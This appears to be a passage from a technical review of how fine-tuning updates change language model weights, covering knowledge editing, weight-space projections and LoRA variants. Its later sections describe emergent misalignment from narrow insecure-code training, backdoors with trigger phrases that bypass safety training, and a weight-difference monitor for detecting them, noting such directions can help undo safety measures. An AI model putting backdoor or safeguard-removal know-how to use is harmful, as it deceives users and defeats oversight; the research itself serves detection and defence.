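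However, Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 59.0 to 17.3 even though the edit kept every direction of the update and the sum of its singular values. When Tian and colleagues removed the limit on that sum, the score fell to 1.7. An update's effect on the model therefore depends on the relative strengths of its directions as well as on which directions it uses. Shuttleworth and colleagues' scaling of intruder dimensions, described earlier, depends on the same fact.

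### Filtering repeated edits

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a model through small, directly computed weight updates. One edit does little damage, but thousands of successive edits can severely damage a model. Zhang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100, using MEMIT, a standard editing method. The edits and the model's general abilities held up at first, but both deteriorated quickly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. By then, the dominant singular directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

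They conclude that damage to the dominant directions is a main cause of the collapse. The timing only partly supports this, because their measure of the whole dominant subspace did not drop sharply until after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds.

Their remedy, REVIVE, works with any editing method. Before applying an update, it uses Xiong and Xie's projection to remove the update's components along the dominant input or output directions. The dominant directions are the strongest ones whose singular values together reach a chosen share of the sum of all singular values.

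The table gives the percentage of edits that took effect after 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B on two sets of facts. Before any editing, the model scored 7.0 on CounterFact and 35.7 on ZsRE.

| Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact with REVIVE | ZsRE | ZsRE with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 95.6 | 0.1 | 83.5 |
| PRUNE | 60.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 56.6 |
| RECT | 60.2 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 84.2 |
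| NSE | 77.6 | 98.9 | 45.6 | 94.4 |

REVIVE also preserved the model's general abilities. On GLUE, MEMIT and RECT brought performance close to zero after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit, a stronger method, did so after 8,000. With REVIVE, the model kept an average of 86% of its performance after 10,000 edits. Over 20,000 CounterFact edits, the filter still improved the success rate by an average of 75% compared with the unfiltered methods.

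The filter didn't stop edits from changing related facts that should have stayed the same. The unedited model got 89.7% of these facts right on CounterFact, compared with 86.1% after editing with NSE and 65.7% after editing with NSE and REVIVE. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method can score well on this measure by failing to edit anything, but 77.6% of NSE's edits succeeded.

The weights also moved very far in these runs, so the collapse is hard to attribute to direction alone. In one MLP matrix of GPT-J, MEMIT raised the Frobenius norm from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and to 20,947 after 10,000. The displacement after 2,000 edits was at least 52 times the norm of the original matrix, and an update that large would probably ruin a model whichever directions it used. With REVIVE, the norm reached only 163 after 10,000 edits, a displacement of at least 55% of the original norm. The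 filter may work mainly by preventing this growth. Shrinking MEMIT's unfiltered edits to the same total norm as REVIVE's would test that.

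## Small weight changes and large changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning often changes a layer's weights by a few per cent or less, so it is tempting to conclude that the model has barely changed. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. The update is small compared with the layer's weights.
2. The layer's output therefore barely changes on the inputs it receives.
3. Small changes in every layer add up to a small change in the whole model.
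4. A small change inside the model leaves its behaviour almost the same.

The claim about size is true of most RL and DPO runs and of some SFT runs. Each of the later steps can fail.

### The inputs a layer receives

For an input x, an update ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔWx. The spectral norm of ΔW limits the length of this change, but its importance depends on its size relative to the layer's usual output, Wx, which is much shorter than the norm of W suggests. If W has 4,096 columns, a random input of length one typically produces an output of length ‖W‖_F/64. If the update has a relative displacement of 1% (‖ΔW‖_F = 0.01‖W‖_F) and is rank one, with its input direction matching this input, the output changes by 0.01‖W‖_F, which is 64% of its usual length.

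How much this matters depends on how often the layer receives such inputs. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs the layer receives, which is their covariance matrix without subtracting the mean. The average squared change in the output is

trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

and its square root is the input-weighted displacement. It equals the ordinary displacement when C is the identity matrix, meaning that inputs are equally strong along every direction and uncorrelated.

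Suppose W = diag(1, 0.5) and C has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries 0.98. The two coordinates of an input are then almost always nearly equal, as in (0.9, 1) or (−1.2, −1.1). The average squared size of an input is 1.98 along the common direction (1, 1)/√2 and 0.02 along the rare direction (1, −1)/√2. The typical output length is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118, which is also the norm of W.

| Update | Relative displacement | Typical change in the output |
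|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.1, reads the common direction | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| Strength 0.1, reads the rare direction | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Strength 0.5, reads the rare direction | 45% | 6.3% |

The last update moves the weights five times as far as the first but changes the output half as much.

The effect can be much stronger in large matrices. If one direction accounts for 10% of the squared length of the inputs to a 4,096-column matrix, an update that acts only on that direction changes the output about 20 times as much as an update with the same displacement spread evenly across all input directions (√(0.1 × 4096) ≈ 20).

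Training tends to produce updates that act on common input directions. For one token, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix W is a column of output errors multiplied by xᵀ, where x is the layer's input. A plain gradient step therefore affects only directions spanned by the layer's inputs during training. Adam rescales each entry, which weakens this restriction. If old abilities use the same input directions as the new data, the update changes them too.

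The average change can also be small when the change on unusual inputs is large. In the example, the update of strength 0.5 has little effect on typical inputs but changes the output for (1, −1) by 63%. A fine-tuned model can therefore behave normally on almost all text and very differently when a rare phrase appears. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model, work this way.

### Noise the size of a real update

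Altaf tested what one can infer about the whole model from an update's size by adding random noise to Qwen3-0.6B. The noise in each attention and MLP matrix had the same Frobenius norm as the real update that turned the base model into the instruct model, which averaged 12.7% of the norm of the weights. One version of the noise also had the same singular values as the real update, but random directions.

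| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in the effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base + Gaussian noise, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base + real update (the instruct model) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct model + Gaussian noise | 11.9% | not reported |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because their updates have the same singular values in every matrix, and therefore the same displacement, spectral norm and stable rank. Yet one update ruined the model and the other produced a working assistant. The difference must come from the directions of the updates and how they fit together across layers.

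Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that never finished. Between 29% and 59% of the noisy base models' answers reached the length limit, compared with 5% for the unedited base model. But only 7% to 8% of the answers that did finish were correct, compared with 63% for the unedited model.

The choice of behavioural test also matters, since post-training did more damage than noise when judged by perplexity alone. On Wikipedia text, the noise raised the base model's perplexity from 18.1 to 33.1, but the real update raised it to 50.1, because an instruct model no longer predicts plain web text well.

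The experiment covers one model, one task and one size of update, which was the largest among the seven instruction-following releases that Altaf measured. Much smaller random updates are probably harmless, since storing weights in bf16 already adds an error of about 0.15%, and models work well in that format. Koubbi and colleagues, who added random updates to the same model, also found that the loss rose sharply only after the noise passed a certain size.

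### Whether an unchanged rank means superficial post-training

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) supported this hypothesis by comparing the effective rank of weight matrices in seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They found almost no change. One key matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 before and after post-training. They inferred that post-training "largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights" and is therefore superficial.

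Effective rank can't support the inference about subspaces, because it depends only on the singular values, which can stay fixed while the directions turn.

Altaf's controls undermine the inference that post-training is superficial. In all seven base and instruct pairs, the real update and a random update of equal size both changed the effective rank of the weights by at most 0.5%. The random update changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real one, so the real update has some structure that noise lacks, but only a comparison with noise reveals this. A nearly unchanged effective rank is compatible with a superficial, deep or destructive change. Altaf adds that this doesn't show that post-training is deep, only that the measurement can't settle the question. Qi and colleagues similarly found that SFT and RL kept the singular values nearly fixed even when they produced functionally different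 models.

Behaviour is a better test of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how large a program, in bits, is needed to bring a model to a given score. Post-training raised the best score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematical reasoning and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. It also greatly reduced the program size needed to reach the best score. For post-trained models, programs larger than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) improved scores very little. This fits the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, although the post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect.

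### Protecting the inputs an ability uses

If an update's effect depends on the inputs a layer receives, a training method could protect an old ability by keeping the update from reading that ability's inputs. Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, do this in four steps:

1. Run 500 to 1,000 example inputs for the old ability through the model. The examples need no correct answers.
2. At each layer, compute the covariance C of the input vectors and take its 16 strongest directions as the columns of Q.
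3. Take the 100 strongest output directions of the base matrix as the columns of U₁.
4. Train a dense matrix M, and use the update (I − U₁U₁ᵀ)M(I − QQᵀ).

The projection on the right removes the update's response to input along Q. Xiong and Xie's projection instead removes its response to the base matrix's dominant input directions. In the two-dimensional example, W's dominant input direction is the first axis, so their rule allows an update that responds to the second axis. Such an update, at strength 0.1, changes the typical output by 8.9%. When Q is set to the common direction, the update can respond only to the rare direction, and the same strength changes the output by 1.3%.

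Fora also adds a diagonal term that adjusts the strengths of the weaker singular components. It changed new-task accuracy by at most 0.21 points.

Zhou and Xie tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B. They first trained the model on translation or on GSM8K, to give it a clear ability that it could lose, and then taught it something else. COGS is a test of turning sentences into logical formulas. The table gives averages over five random seeds, and lower perplexity is better.

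| Method | COGS learned: accuracy | Translation kept: perplexity | Translation learned: perplexity | GSM8K kept: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | not applicable | 4.35 | not applicable | 49.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.0 | 4.74 | 4.79 | 47.4 |
| Projection from W's singular directions | 98.9 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 47.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.8 | 4.77 | 4.79 | 47.3 |
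| L2 anchoring | 98.5 | 4.75 | 4.79 | 47.1 |
| Matching the old model's outputs | 92.1 | 4.39 | 5.03 | 48.3 |
| Fora | 98.7 | 4.39 | 4.80 | 48.8 |

Fora kept the old ability best, or tied for best, in both experiments. Projecting away from the base matrix's singular directions did slightly worse than no protection. In a third experiment, which taught GSM8K to the translation model, full fine-tuning did little harm (perplexity 4.40). Fora averaged 4.35 and beat full fine-tuning in each of the five runs, by 0.04 to 0.07.

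The two anchoring methods behaved almost exactly like full fine-tuning, which suggests that their penalties were too weak to have much effect. The comparison with singular directions is more informative because only the input-side projection changes.

Q may not capture anything specific to translation or mathematics. In the experiment on preserving GSM8K accuracy, protecting four directions gave 48.6% and protecting 64 gave 49.0%. The covariance is computed without subtracting the mean, so if a layer's inputs have a large average, the strongest direction will lie close to that average, and most kinds of text may share that direction. Blocking it would weaken the update's effect on nearly everything. Zhou and Xie plan to compare Q with random directions, but 16 random directions out of thousands would hardly restrict an update. Computing Q from unrelated text would be a harder test.

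The method loses little accuracy on the new task. It lost 0.3 points on COGS, and its translation score fell from 0.396 to 0.390 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The larger drawback is that the developer must know in advance which ability to protect and have typical inputs for it. Each run protected only one ability, and all the experiments used a single 1.7-billion-parameter model. The full version also trains as many parameters as ordinary fine-tuning. A low-rank version kept translation perplexity at 4.38, versus 4.54 for ordinary LoRA, but CorDA, an earlier method that uses input covariances only to choose LoRA's starting point, did equally well.

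One of the paper's side experiments is evidence against judging a weight change by how much it moves the dominant directions. Zhou and Xie trained only the diagonal term, which leaves the 100 strongest components of every matrix unchanged and turns no singular direction. After training on SVAMP, a set of simpler mathematics problems, the model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.7%. LoRA did only slightly worse, at 20.4%. The model may not have lost the ability, because SVAMP may have taught it a short answer format that doesn't suit GSM8K.

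### SC-LoRA

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, used activations a year earlier, but on the output side and only to choose where LoRA starts. They run 256 examples of the new task and 256 of the knowledge to protect through the model, compute the covariance of each layer's outputs for both sets, and combine them:

(1 − β) × new-task covariance − β × protected covariance

The r strongest directions of this difference capture much of the new task and little of the protected knowledge. They become the columns of B, and A starts as BᵀW. As in PiSSA, the frozen part of the matrix is W − BA, so the layer starts with its original weights. The setting β controls the balance between learning the new task and preserving the protected knowledge.

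The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's scores after training on 100,000 mathematics examples. The knowledge score is the average over three sets of factual questions, and the mathematics score is the average over GSM8K and MATH.

| Method | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.8 | not reported |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4 | 28.6 |
| LoRA | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| CorDA, knowledge-preserving version | 21.4 | 25.8 |
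| SC-LoRA, β = 0.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

SC-LoRA also preserved safety training. A judge model scored Llama-2-7b-Chat's answers to malicious questions before and after the model was trained to summarise conversations. The share given the worst harmfulness score was 1.2% before training, and afterwards it was 5.5% with full fine-tuning, 2.4% with LoRA and 0% with SC-LoRA at β = 0.9. Some of these differences are only a few answers out of 330, and every result comes from a single run.

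The adapter is free to move away from its starting directions, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that protection can fade over longer training. Accuracy on NQ-open, the question set that supplied the protected examples, still fell from 18.9 to 10.6. The low learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵) also put ordinary LoRA at a disadvantage, as it did in PiSSA's comparison. In a second safety experiment, raising LoRA's learning rate improved its mathematics score from 31.7 to 41.9 but made the model much less safe.

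### Broad misalignment from narrow, low-rank training

Emergent misalignment is a clear case of a narrow update with broad effects. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code, with no mention of harm in the examples, made it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, describes and re-runs this set-up. A rank-one adapter on a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix has 10,240 trainable numbers, less than one for every million weights in that model. Its update can still be large, because the set-up used α = 256, which made the multiplier α/r 256 instead of the usual 1 or 2.

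*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B, using the same 6,000 examples of insecure code and 750 training steps for each. On eight questions unrelated to code, the model gave coherent but misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

They trace the difference to a "persona" direction in the model's internal vectors. Rank-one training moved those vectors towards the persona (cosine +0.17), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it (−0.10). A second measure of the persona was negative for both methods, but lower for full fine-tuning. When they added the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This supports a modest causal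 role for the direction.

Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank update has little capacity to learn the details of insecure code, so adopting a generally harmful persona is an easy way to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow behaviour directly. On their account, the structure of the update matters here and its norm doesn't. But rank was not the only difference between the recipes. The learning rates also differed, and the LoRA variant divides α by √r instead of r, which gives a multiplier of 11.3 instead of 2.

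Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general. When the training data contained openly harmful medical advice, it made around 20% of the model's answers misaligned.

### Blocking one direction of the update

If a single direction carries an unwanted persona, a developer might be able to find it in the update and train again without it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that does this. It fine-tunes the model once with ordinary LoRA and takes the strongest output direction u and input direction v of each matrix's update. It then discards that model and trains again from the start. At every step, it removes one component from each matrix's gradient G:

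G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

This holds a single number per matrix, uᵀWv, almost fixed. The model keeps whatever pretraining put there, and training can't add to it.

The method works if the persona dominates the update. Suppose each training example contributes a gradient with two parts, a persona part that always points along the same uvᵀ and a task part that varies. Over N examples, the persona parts add up in proportion to N, while the random variation in the task parts grows only with √N. The consistent part of the task gradient also grows with N, but a complex task spreads it over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the update's top direction pair and the true persona pair is at least

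1 − 2m/(p√d)

once N is large, where p is the average strength of the persona part, m is the size of the average task gradient and d is the number of directions it spreads over. If the persona part is five times as strong and the task covers 25 directions, the overlap is at least 1 − 2/25 = 0.92.

| Training data and model | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32 billion parameters | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% |
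| | Insecure code written, as trained | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Match to the trained style (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5 billion | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |
| | Quality of financial advice (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Before training, the model in the last experiment gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the drift. The model's financial advice scored 1.69 before training, better than after either kind of training.

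Holding one number fixed in each of 196 matrices removed most of the misalignment in the medical experiment. The restriction would look negligible if measured by how far the weights moved. The main comparisons don't include blocking the second-strongest direction pair or a random pair, which would show how much the result depends on which pair is blocked.

Altaf's updates from ordinary text also had a strong top direction, so a strong top direction is not in itself a sign of an unwanted persona. GRASP's guarantee doesn't apply when the persona signal is weak, so someone still has to inspect what the direction does.

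Drake and Eberstadt also steered the internal vectors of a 32-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%, and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. They conclude that removing a direction helps when the persona is a shortcut and can hurt when it is part of a more distributed solution. GRASP did reduce misalignment from the same kind of data, but it used LoRA on a much smaller model and restricted the weights, not the internal vectors.

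### Monitoring the top directions of a weight difference

Weight differences can also help detect hidden behaviour in models whose training data is secret. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and take the 20 strongest output directions of the difference for each attention output and MLP down-projection matrix. While the model runs, they compute the cosine between each token's internal vector and each direction, and track the highest and lowest values so far. They flag any input that produces a value outside this range, then widen the range to include that value.

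If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest of n inputs has a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along one direction, so the false-alarm rate across t directions is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so its false-alarm rate is at most 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that bypass safety training when a trigger phrase appears. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered answers, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in ordinary traffic. It did much better in a new run with different trigger words.

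The direction of change in a model's internal vectors was a more reliable signal than the size of the change. On five backdoored models, a detector based on the size of the difference between the two models' internal vectors caught 12% to 97% of the triggered prompts, while the direction-based monitor caught 99% to 100%. Using the top directions of the fine-tuned weights, instead of those of the weight difference, worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others, so the new behaviour doesn't reliably appear among the fine-tuned matrix's dominant directions.

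The monitor did less well on models that had been trained to forget a topic, flagging 36% to 95% of their answers on that topic. The directions can also help undo some safety measures.

To audit released models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model describe the conversations at the extremes of each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with one or two in the other models. They also gave each model 50 prompts that suited emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

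An audit like this can miss behaviours that never appear in the conversations, and it can leave out topics that were in the training data. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples the researchers sampled, but it didn't appear in any of the descriptions of OLMo's directions.
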